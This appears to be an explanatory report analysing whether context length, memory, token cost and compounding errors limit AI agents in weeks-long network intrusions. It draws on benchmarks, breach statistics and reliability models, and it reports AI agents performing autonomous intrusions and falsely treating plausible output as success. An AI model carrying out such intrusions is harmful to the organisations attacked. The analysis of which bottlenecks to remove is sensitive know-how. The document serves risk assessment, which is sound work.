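# How context, memory and computing budget limit long cyber intrusions by AI agents

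## What a weeks-long intrusion asks of an AI agent

A network intrusion is a break-in to an organisation's computers. The intruder usually has to find a way in, work out which machines exist, gain further access, reach the data or systems they came for, and often stay unnoticed. Language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now perform many of these steps with little help. A common claim is that they do the individual steps well but still cannot sustain a long operation, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and weeks of work require a lot of computing.

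AI systems do well on single actions, though unevenly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, one system found 77% of the software vulnerabilities that organisers had planted in the final of the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest. Another system placed in the top 3% at picoCTF 2025, a hacking contest at high-school level, but then solved nothing at PlaidCTF, a contest for professionals. AI systems do worse on long operations. The same review attributes the limits of autonomous attacks to AI systems being unable to "reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". It reports that they run irrelevant commands, lose track of the operation's state, and fail to recover from simple errors unless a person steps in. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) reports a similar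 pattern in PentestEval, a benchmark of penetration testing (authorised attacks that check an organisation's defences). Even when agents score highly on each stage, their success over the whole sequence falls to 31% or less.

None of the three failures in that list is clearly a shortage of context or computing. An agent can lose track because its history no longer fits in its context, because it wrote down something false on the first day, or because somebody changed the network on the second. So there is decent evidence that agents fail in these ways, but the usual explanation, that they run short of context or computing, needs its own evidence.

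Not every system shows the symptom. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a systematic review of 111 studies. It includes the case of Incalmo, a research system that reached its targets in 37 of 40 laboratory test networks, compared with 3 for the strongest rival. According to the February 2026 safety review, there were no known reports of a general-purpose AI system carrying out an attack from start to finish outside the laboratory. But by September, *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reported that, according to Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike, agents were running full intrusions in minutes and his firm had tracked 26 such cases in 30 days. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so its count deserves some caution.

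### A harmless example

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) notes similar limits in software engineering and web navigation, and infers that they are not specific to penetration testing. A programming task can therefore illustrate most of the terms.

Suppose a company asks an AI system to repair a 400,000-line payroll program that pays some part-time staff the wrong holiday allowance. The repair takes four days. The fault has causes in dozens of files, the full set of tests takes hours to run, and the company's programmers keep changing the code during the repair.

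The agent's model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. The instructions, the files the model has opened, the output of every test and the model's own earlier text all share that space. At ten tokens a line, the payroll program comes to four million tokens, so a model with a window of one million could not hold all of it at once.

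A model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software lets it act on that text. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (LLMs are large language models). In the payroll case, the model outputs a request for a file, the software opens the file and returns the contents, and the model then picks its next action. One action together with its result is a step. The harness is the software that runs the tools, stores the files and selects what goes into the window. *From Capability to Assurance* cites CHECKMATE, a penetration-testing system whose designers kept the same model, changed only the harness, and improved success by more than 20% at less than half the cost.

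A run is one continuous attempt by one agent, from first instruction to stop. The payroll repair will probably need several runs. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Most complex projects do not fit in a single context window, and in November 2025 Anthropic still regarded steady progress across many windows as an unsolved problem.

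Agents commonly bridge the gap through compaction or external memory. In compaction, the harness replaces a nearly full history with a shorter summary. With external memory, the agent writes notes or files outside the window and reads them back when needed. Anthropic has described a coding set-up that uses external memory, in which one agent splits a product specification into a task list, another implements the features one at a time, and files carry the context from session to session. Both methods lose information. If the payroll summary records that the agent has corrected the holiday rule in three of five places but not which three, the next run has to check all five. Anthropic's advice on compaction warns that it can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later.

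Harnesses also contain assumptions about what a model cannot do, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* cautions that these become outdated as models improve. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers added resets to the harness. A limit that researchers measure with one model in one harness may not exist with a different model or harness.

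State is what is currently true of the task, such as which files the agent has corrected, which tests pass, and what the other programmers have changed since. A campaign is an intrusion that someone pursues over days or weeks, usually through many runs.

### Why intrusions last for weeks

A large organisation may have thousands of machines, and an intruder typically starts on one that holds nothing of interest. An intruder can also lose access when users change passwords or sessions time out. Administrators reconfigure the network, sometimes because they have noticed something but more often for routine maintenance. Intruders spend much of the remaining time waiting, for instance for a particular person to return to work or for someone to produce the information an espionage service wants. The payroll agent faces mild versions of most of these problems, but it has no opponent. If it repeats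 a test, it loses an hour, whereas an intruder who repeats a probe may set off an alarm.

The standard figures for how long intruders stay come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which is based on breaches that the Google-owned firm investigated for the affected organisations in calendar year 2025. Its main measure is dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before anyone detects the intrusion. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives a global median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote technical jobs under false identities. Because these workers enter as employees, their long stays are weak evidence of how difficult a break-in is.

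The longest stays last much longer than that. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, malware that gives intruders a hidden way back in, stays averaged 393 days. According to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025), Chinese state-sponsored intruders gained lasting access to one victim in April 2024. They were still using it on 3 September 2025, at least sixteen months later, according to a passage of CISA's analysis quoted in Security Affairs' *BRICKSTORM backdoor exposed*.

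Dwell time depends partly on how well defenders detect intruders, so it doesn't show how long the job itself takes. Mandiant reports that the intruders who stayed hidden for longer in 2025 had often settled in devices at the network's edge, such as routers, which standard monitoring tools typically do not cover. Dwell time also counts calendar days, and an intruder who spends 122 days inside a network may be active on only a few of them. An AI agent's quiet weeks use almost no computing, because a model that is not running reads no tokens. But the network can change during those weeks, leaving the agent's notes out of date.

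Many intrusions don't require long memory. The median time between one criminal group breaking in and a second taking over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. These figures cover only the hand-off, not the whole attack, but they fit a pattern in which criminals seeking money move quickly while spies stay longer. If agents are bad at long campaigns, that limits espionage more than ransomware.

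Almost all of this describes human intruders. Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches came directly from AI, and the durations it reports are best read as describing what people do, which an agent may or may not have to match.

### Four limits that people run together

"Context length and processing capacity" is a loose phrase, and it can refer to several obstacles with different remedies.

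The plainest obstacle is the size of the context window. In the example, the payroll program has four million tokens and the window holds one million, so the program doesn't fit, however capable the model is. Developers publish window sizes, which makes them easy to compare and probably explains some of the attention they get. A bigger window removes this obstacle, and good external memory gets around much of it.

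A model may also make poor use of text that does fit in its context window. Suppose the payroll agent read early on that staff at one branch have an unusual contract. Two days later the sentence is still in the window, but the model writes code that ignores it. Context degradation, or context rot, is the fall in a model's accuracy as its input grows. Anthropic reports that this happens gradually in all models, though less steeply in some. Its explanation is that a model has to relate every token to every other, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the input's length, and that models see fewer long texts than short ones in training. This developer's explanation is plausible, but the fall in recall itself has better support, from tests in which a model has to find one planted fact in a long text.

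The agent's notes also have to stay accurate. If a programmer renames a function on Tuesday and the notes still have the old name on Wednesday, the agent will go wrong even with an enormous context window and perfect recall. The 111-study review found many such errors in penetration testing. According to Help Net Security's summary, agents work from outdated information, attach facts to the wrong machine or account, and accept plausible output as proof that an action succeeded. To catch these errors, the agent has to check its notes against the systems themselves, and every check takes further steps.

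Those steps use up the token budget, the number of tokens an agent may use on a task before it is stopped. Without special measures, the model processes its whole history again at each step, so each step costs more than the last. An attacker needs money for the tokens and also continued access to a model. The safety review notes that experimental malware that relies on an outside AI service stops working once the provider suspends the account, and that current models are too large to include in the malware itself.

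Easing one limit often makes another worse. An agent that fills a huge context window needs fewer summaries, but it uses more of its computing budget on each step and may recall less of what the window holds. Frequent checks keep its record of the network accurate but also use up the budget. The usual claim covers the window and the budget but leaves out the other two limits, and this omission matters. If agents mostly fail because their record of the network has become inaccurate, larger windows and cheaper tokens will help less than people expect, and a better harness could remove much of the obstacle without a new model.

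A person can also make up for what the agent lacks. In most operations so far, according to the safety review, people have supplied the strategy, divided the work into manageable pieces and stepped in after errors. In one intrusion that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025, models did 80–90% of the work and people made the critical decisions. Because an operator can remember last week's events for the agent, the four limits constrain an agent most when it works alone.

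### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Calculations from window sizes, prices and error rates can show that a plan is impossible or unaffordable under stated assumptions, but not that real agents meet those assumptions. Controlled experiments, which vary one factor and hold the others constant, can identify the cause of a failure, though usually on tasks much shorter and tidier than an intrusion. A cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence, can show whether an agent completes a whole attack within a given budget. It shows much less about weeks of work against people who respond, and the 111-study review still calls for long-running ranges with active defence. Incident records prove that something happened on a real network, but they rarely allow a confident judgement of how much the AI contributed, and they omit intrusions that nobody noticed. A trend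 line shows how fast a measured quantity has changed, but not whether it will keep changing or whether it was the quantity that mattered.

Test scores can also be too high or too low. They are too high if the training data included the test material, and too low if the testers failed to draw out what the model can do. The safety review mentions cases in which outside groups reportedly found more cyber capability than pre-release tests had measured, by using better software around the same model. An agent's failure in a test is therefore weaker evidence than its success, at least when the test material was not in the training data, because the agent might have succeeded with different software.

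## Calculations of memory, cost and error over many steps

Arguments that agents cannot sustain a long operation often rest on a calculation that the history takes too much memory, that re-reading it costs too much, or that small errors accumulate until failure is nearly certain. Anyone can check the arithmetic by hand. Most of the disagreement is about the assumptions, some of which have changed considerably since 2024.

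### How memory grows with context

Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The layer computes three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, key and value. Roughly, the query encodes what information to look for, the key encodes what information the token holds, and the value is the information itself. To process a new token, the layer scores its query against the key of every earlier token, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The result is softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V, where q is the new token's query, K and V hold the earlier keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. Each layer has several heads, which do this in parallel.

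Adding a token does not change the keys and values of the tokens before it. The software that runs the model therefore stores them instead of computing them again. This store is the key-value cache, and its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per key × bytes per number × tokens,

where the 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value.

Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates how much memory the KV cache needs for Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta. The model has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of 128 dimensions, and uses 16-bit (two-byte) numbers. One token needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, so a million tokens need 328 GB. An Nvidia H100, a common chip for running AI models, has 80 GB of fast memory, so the cache for a million-token history would fill more than four of them. The model's weights,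 the numbers it learned in training, take another 140 GB.

The cache also slows generation, because with full attention the chip has to read all of it to produce each new token. Singh calculates that moving these bytes limits the speed, since the arithmetic takes little time. Providers normally spread their costs by serving many users at once with one shared copy of the weights. But each user needs a separate cache, so sharing helps less as contexts get longer.

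These figures are for a particular design, and open models have since moved away from it. Llama-3-70B already saves memory by having 64 query heads share 8 key-value heads. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, went further with its V3 model, which stores a compressed version of the keys and values. According to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026), this takes 1,152 bytes per token in each layer, compared with 4,096 for Llama-3-70B. The cache is smaller, but it still grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

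The 2026 models also merge tokens, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of layer that do this. Some layers combine the keys and values of a few neighbouring tokens into one entry, and each new token attends only to the entries that a quick scoring step ranks highest. Other layers merge much larger groups but attend to all the merged entries. Both kinds keep the most recent tokens uncompressed. *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU--GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) reports fourfold compression in 21 layers and 128-fold in 20.

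DeepSeek estimates that, at a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 10% of the cache and 27% of the computation per token of its predecessor, V3.2. It also estimates that the V4 cache is about 2% of the size of one with a common layout of eight key-value heads, 128 dimensions and 16-bit numbers. The Llama example uses that layout, and 2% of its 328 GB is less than 7 GB.

In September 2026 the company reduced the cache again. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that reusing cached entries across layers and storing them as 4-bit numbers brings the cache down to 890 bytes per token. A million tokens take 0.9 GB, about 1/370 of the Llama figure. This counts only the part of the cache that grows with the text. Each layer also keeps a fixed number of recent tokens in full. The computation needed to produce one token rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million.

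These figures come from the developer and cover one family of models, so they show what is possible but are little evidence of what is typical. Compression also discards detail. Singh points out that methods which delete cached tokens can fail abruptly on tasks whose answers might lie anywhere in the text. DeepSeek merges tokens instead of deleting them, and reports only a marginal loss from the 4-bit numbers. An extreme case, included in the comparison in *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), is a mechanism whose cache stays the same size however long the text gets, so it must lose more as the text grows. Recall tests are needed to show whether the payroll agent would still find the sentence about the one branch with an unusual contract, because memory calculations cannot show this.

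Still, memory no longer rules out a context of a million tokens. For anyone who runs such a model on their own machines, the weights are now a larger problem than the cache. The main part of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, which would take 276 GB even at half a byte each, about 300 times as much as the million-token cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* identifies the remaining bottleneck as reading new input, storing caches between requests and moving them around. This especially affects agents, because they read far more than they write.

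### What it costs to re-read the history

Suppose an agent re-reads its whole history at each step, and each step adds 2,000 tokens, counting both the model's text and the result that comes back. After 500 steps the history fills a million-token window. The model processes 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second, and a million at the last. The total is 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 500), or 250.5 million tokens, so the model has read each token about 250 times on average.

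The total computation grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples it. This growth sounds like the most serious computing obstacle to long campaigns.

Prompt caching greatly reduces the cost of re-reading. The provider keeps the key-value cache from the previous call and, if the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, computes only what is new. According to *Silent and Costly* (2026), providers charge roughly a tenth of the normal price for cached input, and responses can arrive up to 80% faster. In the example, the provider charges full price for one million new tokens and a tenth of the price for the other 249.5 million. The total equals about 26 million tokens at full price, or a tenth of the bill without caching. But re-reading still accounts for 96% of that total, and the cost still grows with the square of the number of steps.

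Actual savings are smaller. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured 500 agent sessions on four models from three providers, each session with 10,000 tokens of standing instructions, and found that caching cut costs by 41% to 80%. Part of the gap is presumably because caching does not reduce the cost of the text that the models write.

Because caching requires an exact match, changing one word near the start of the prompt forces the provider to process everything after it again. An agent that keeps its notes at the top of the prompt and edits them at every step would therefore lose most of the caching discount. Compaction also breaks the match, but it leaves much less to read. If the harness replaces the history with a 10,000-token summary after every 100 steps, the model reads about 55 million tokens over 500 steps even without caching, compared with 250 million if it kept the full history.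 By the end, however, the window no longer contains the original text of the first 400 steps.

If an agent sits idle for a week, the provider may discard its cache, and the model then has to process the full history again at full price when the agent resumes. That is at most one million tokens in a campaign that has already used 26 million, so the bill depends much more on the number of steps than on the number of days. Whether 26 million tokens is a lot depends on token prices and on how many steps an intrusion takes, which only cyber tests can measure.

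### How small error rates compound

If an agent succeeds at each step with probability r, and a task needs H steps that must all succeed, the chance of completing the task is r multiplied by itself H times:

P = r^H

The odds of completing a long operation depend heavily on r, the probability of completing each step. At r = 0.99, an agent completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time, which is the usual reason given for calling long autonomous operations hopeless. At r = 0.999, it completes 1,000 steps 37% of the time.

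For an even chance of finishing a task of H steps, an agent's error rate per step has to be about 0.69/H. This is one error in roughly 1,400 steps for a 1,000-step task, and one in 14,000 for a 10,000-step task. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can take on tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. A gain in per-step reliability that would look tiny on a benchmark can therefore take an agent from almost certain failure to a fair chance. The per-step reliabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 are illustrative, and experiments on long tasks have measured what real agents achieve.

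The formula holds only if every step must succeed, no error can be repaired, r is the same at every step, and errors at different steps are independent. Real tasks violate all four conditions to some extent, so the formula's result can be too high or too low.

On a long task, an agent's ability to notice and repair mistakes matters as much as its ability to avoid them. If the agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but catches and repairs 99% of those errors, only one step in 10,000 leaves lasting damage, and the agent completes 1,000 steps about 90% of the time (0.9999^1000). It would finish about 37% of the time if it repaired 90% of its errors, less than 1% of the time if it repaired half, and almost never if it repaired none.

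A 99% repair rate is generous, though agents seem to be getting better at recovering from mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the research organisation METR, reports that newer models were much more likely to adapt after a mistake, while GPT-4 tended to repeat failed actions. The newer models still struggled in messier settings without clear feedback. Intrusions often take place in such settings, since an agent rarely gets a clear signal from the network that a step has gone wrong.

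Checking for errors also uses many tokens. If the agent follows each of its 500 steps with a check of the same size, its history grows to two million tokens and it reads about a billion tokens in total. This would be practical only with caching and compaction, and compaction introduces errors of its own.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. If errors cluster in some runs, an agent completes long tasks more often than the formula predicts. Suppose that half of an agent's runs go perfectly, while in the other half it makes an unrepaired error on 2% of steps. The average success rate at the first step is still 99%, but half the runs complete all 1,000 steps, whereas the formula gives 0.004%.

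Clustering can also hurt, because an early mistake can make later ones more likely. For instance, an agent may write a false fact in its notes and then plan around it. When this happens, r falls during the run, so an estimate of r from the first few steps is too high. The false belief also makes errors harder to repair, because the agent uses it to check its work. An agent that takes plausible output as proof of success, as some did in the 111-study review, would pass its own check every time.

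Some errors cannot be repaired. The payroll agent can go back to an earlier version of a file, but it cannot recall a payment to the wrong account or restore the only copy of a backup after deleting it. Likewise, an intruder cannot undo being noticed once a defender has seen an alarm and started to investigate.

Even a small share of irreversible errors lowers the chance of success. If r stays at 0.99 and the agent repairs 99% of reversible errors, but one error in twenty is irreversible, it completes 1,000 steps 55% of the time, down from 90%. Repairing every reversible error would raise that only to 61%. If one error in ten is irreversible and the repair rate is still 99%, the agent finishes 34% of the time. These shares are invented, and good measurements of them for real networks are hard to find. But the calculation shows why long operations are harder against a watchful defender than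 on a passive test network. Better detection turns mistakes that the agent could have repaired into mistakes that end the operation, and getting better at repair doesn't help with those.

### The half-life model

The formula r^H has an awkward feature, which is that nobody can say exactly what counts as one step. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, removed the problem by using human working time instead. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call the chance of failure in the next moment, given survival so far, the hazard rate. If it is constant, success falls exponentially with the length of the task, as the amount of a radioactive substance does over time:

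S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time a person would need for the task, and h is the agent's half-life, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is why an agent that can do an eight-hour task cannot simply do two in a row.

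The data came from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, in which METR tested agents on 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning, and recorded or estimated how long each took a person. METR fitted a curve of success against human time for each model. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%, and on Ord's account this is the half-life. According to METR (2026), a time horizon is the amount of human labour an AI system can replace, not how long it can work alone.

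Ord favored the exponential curve partly because it is simpler, with one adjustable number where METR's has two, and by eye it fitted the results about as well. A possible explanation for the curve is that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. Ord cautioned that other kinds of task might give another pattern, because METR scored its tasks automatically, the agents did not deal with other agents, and their resource limits were loose.

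METR's figures allow a check on the constant-hazard model, which predicts that the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But across models, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter as long as the 50% horizons. Later data fit the prediction even less well. In a March 2026 note on its modelling, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then its top model, at just under 12 hours. The 80% horizon was only a little over one hour, where constant hazard predicts nearly four.

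Some of that gap may come from the measurement. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and METR's curve can fit those failures only by becoming flatter everywhere, which widens the gap. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon nearly doubled. The human times are also noisy. METR found that 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, and noise that large tends to lower 80% horizons and raise the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

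Hamilton (2026) raised a second challenge by reanalysing METR's data with a Weibull curve, which generalises the exponential by adding a shape parameter, k. The hazard is constant when k = 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, at 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. On this reading, an agent that has survived the difficult start of a task is less likely to fail later, and the effect is stronger for people.

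In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate", because k was significantly below 1 for every model. If so, agents would do better on long tasks and worse on short ones than the half-life model suggests.

The choice of curve greatly changes the predicted success rate for campaign-length work. The table gives predictions for an agent with a 12-hour 50% horizon. The Weibull and METR curves both use a shape of 0.6, which is in Hamilton's range. In METR's formula, this value also roughly reproduces the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6.

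| Human time for the task | Constant hazard | Weibull curve | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 94% | 86% | 82% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 10% | 24% | 33% |
| 160 hours | 0.01% | 4% | 17% |

The last row is four weeks of work for one person, and its predictions differ by a factor of well over a thousand. We cannot tell from the data which predictions in the lower two rows are better, because METR's tasks stop at 30 hours. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had measured human times for just five of them. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's fitted about equally well, and both again did similarly well when METR tested several curves on tasks it had held back. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk about early work that breaks tasks into sequential steps, describes a better account of how results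 correlate between models, but does not settle how the tasks themselves are structured.

A more serious problem with inferring a falling hazard from these curves, which Ord raised in a footnote in 2025, is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks have a half-life of 2 hours, the other half have one of 30 hours, and the hazard within each task is constant. The agent would succeed on 41% of ten-hour tasks. If the overall hazard were also constant, it would succeed on 17% of twenty-hour tasks (41% squared), but the true figure is 32%, because nearly all the remaining successes come from the easier tasks. The overall curve would therefore suggest that the agent becomes more reliable as it works, even though its hazard within each task never changes.

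Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that a Weibull curve with k below 1 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. The same holds for METR's curve when its slope is below 1. But METR ran each agent several times on each task, and Zhao gets more information from these repeated runs. If hazard is constant, two separate runs of a task carry the same total risk as one run of a task twice as long, so the chance that both succeed should equal the chance of succeeding once at double the length. The chance of succeeding at double the length is higher than the chance that both short runs succeed if hazard falls during a task, and lower if it rises.

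Using this test, Zhao finds no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, the results suggest a rising hazard, as would happen if errors compound. The evidence from the second release is mixed. Three of the five leading models that Zhao could test in the same way show a rising hazard. But in an analysis of all pairs of runs, restricted to tasks with measured human times, none of ten models does.

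This is a preprint by a single author who used AI assistants for much of the mathematics, and its conclusions depend on assumptions that can't be checked with METR's data. One is that repeated runs fail independently once the difficulty of the task is fixed. Another is that a four-hour task behaves like a two-hour task that continues for longer. Difficulty for agents may instead grow faster than the time tasks take people, and Zhao acknowledges that the data fit this explanation too. The criticism of the earlier reanalyses is better supported than the positive finding, because it is a mathematical result about what can be inferred from one curve.

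The half-life model in its original form does not describe METR's overall results well, but it may still be roughly right within a given task. Launching many runs may not make up for an agent's unreliability, because repeated runs of the same task often have the same outcome. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, which found that METR's repeated runs of a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Three independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, would produce at least one success 88% of the time, but extra attempts add nothing if the agent can either always do the task or never do it.

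Zhao proposes testing agents on the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs and deliberately planted errors. This would separate the difficulty of the task from the agent's tendency to compound its mistakes, and directly measure recovery from errors.

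## Tests of how well models use a long context

Researchers usually measure how well a model uses a long context by giving it texts of several lengths and asking questions whose answers they already know. If the score falls as the text grows, the model shows context degradation.

### How the tests work

The simplest test is the needle in a haystack. The tester hides a sentence such as "The Leeds branch closes on Thursdays" in a long, unrelated text, then asks when the Leeds branch closes. The model can find the answer by matching words, because "Leeds branch" appears in both the sentence and the question. Mai and Attia (2025) note in *HELM Long Context* that earlier models failed even this test. Their Stanford comparison of leading models uses harder tasks, including answering questions that combine facts from different places and summarizing whole books.

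NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, makes the test harder by removing the words shared by the question and the hidden sentence. For example, the hidden sentence might be "Marta lives next door to the Eiffel Tower" and the question "Who has been to Paris?" Searching for "Paris" finds nothing, so the model has to connect the tower with the city while it reads.

Some tests add near-copies of the answer. In MRCR, which OpenAI and Google both use, the model reads a long made-up conversation in which a user repeats the same request, say for a poem about penguins. The model then has to reproduce one particular poem, such as the fifth. Its score measures how closely the reply matches the right text. The common "8-needle" version contains eight of these requests, so a model that found all eight poems but didn't know their order would pick the right one an eighth of the time.

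The answer may also be spread over the whole text. GraphWalks fills the context window with a list of links between coded points, and the model must find, for example, which points it can reach from a given start in a certain number of links. *CorpusQA* (2026) tests models with questions about entire collections of documents. On such tests, a model can read every line correctly and still combine them wrongly.

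### Early results

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) gave models a question and a set of documents, and varied only the position of the document that held the answer. Models did best when that document came first or last. According to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), accuracy fell by more than 30% when the answer was in the middle, and the pattern held for six families of models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 1.3.

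NoLiMa kept the question and the hidden sentence fixed and lengthened the surrounding text. By 32,000 tokens, most of the models had lost more than half of their short-text accuracy, although all had windows of at least 128,000 tokens. In the same year, the company Chroma tested 18 models on questions of constant difficulty in longer and longer texts and found that accuracy declined, an effect it called "context rot". Chroma sells a database that picks out short passages for models to read, so it has a commercial interest in people distrusting long windows.

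Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, points out that these studies changed length and content together, so their results can't show which of the two made the models perform worse. A longer text usually has more sentences that resemble the answer.

Du and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of context length. They hid the added text from the model's attention but left every token's position number unchanged, so the model saw only the relevant text and the question. Accuracy still dropped by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens, and they concluded that length hurts performance even when retrieval is perfect.

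### Scores of the 2026 models

Much of the drop in MRCR scores at longer contexts has disappeared in less than a year. R&D World reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 77% at 128,000 tokens and 26.3% at a million when it came out in November 2025. The table shows 8-needle scores for models from 2026. The Gemini scores come from Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, those for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the other two from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a compilation on a personal website.

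| Model | Up to 128,000 tokens | 256,000 to 512,000 | Up to a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | — | — | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | — | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | — | — | 36.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91.8% | — | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | — | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | — | 100.0% | 96.3% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because Google and OpenAI run separate versions of the test. In the last column, OpenAI's scores cover texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, while Google's are for exactly a million. R&D World noted that Anthropic's 76% was self-reported and not independently confirmed, which is true of nearly every number here.

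OpenAI's score in the longest range rose from 36.6% in March 2026 to 96.3% in September, close to the 98.2% that GPT-5.2 had scored on short texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-5.2's published results stopped at 256,000 tokens, so the steep part of the drop in scores only became visible when GPT-5.4 brought a larger window. Cheaper models have also improved, at least at moderate lengths. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports 97.0% at up to 128,000 tokens, but it leaves out the million-token score that the previous card included.

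Progress has not been steady. According to CodingFleet, a vendor's blog, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 32.2% at a million tokens, down from 76% for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. If that is right, a new model can be better overall but much worse at using a long context, and users can't tell this from the size of its context window.

Scores also depend on the type of question. GPT-6 Astra, nearly perfect on MRCR, scored 71.8% on GraphWalks, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 96.2% in the same comparison. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* gives 95.2% for a sister model on texts of 256,000 to a million tokens. On the part of GraphWalks that involves following links outward from a starting point, Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 79.4% at a million tokens and Opus 4.8 scored 68.1%, according to a reader's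 summary of Anthropic's system card on Hacker News. The best scores on both tests are therefore nearly perfect, but GPT-6 Astra's score is nearly perfect only on MRCR.

Independent evaluators find the same unevenness. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 6,438 questions across eight abilities, at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro led at 128,000 tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 at a million. When the researchers extended the range from 128,000 tokens to a million, seven models moved by at least two ranks. A model that retrieves facts well doesn't necessarily use them well, and some models' ranks differed by as many as 12 places between the test's two layers of abilities.

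Models' scores still fall most with length when the questions are about a whole text. In *CorpusQA*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.19 at 128,000 tokens and 50.73 at a million, the best score among the three models tested at the longer length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) instead keeps its synthetic texts at 128,000 tokens and makes the questions harder. The models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6. Several did well on the easier questions, but every model's score collapsed as the difficulty rose. A score at 128,000 tokens therefore depends on the question at least as much as on the length.

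All of these independent tests used models that developers have since replaced, so Astra and Carbon may not fail in the same places. Developers' own figures for newer models come mostly from MRCR and GraphWalks, and show large gains. Performance now seems to fall very little with longer contexts when models have to find passages and tell them apart. It also seems to fall much less than before when they have to combine information across a million tokens, but that result comes from one artificial test, and we have little recent evidence from more realistic ones.

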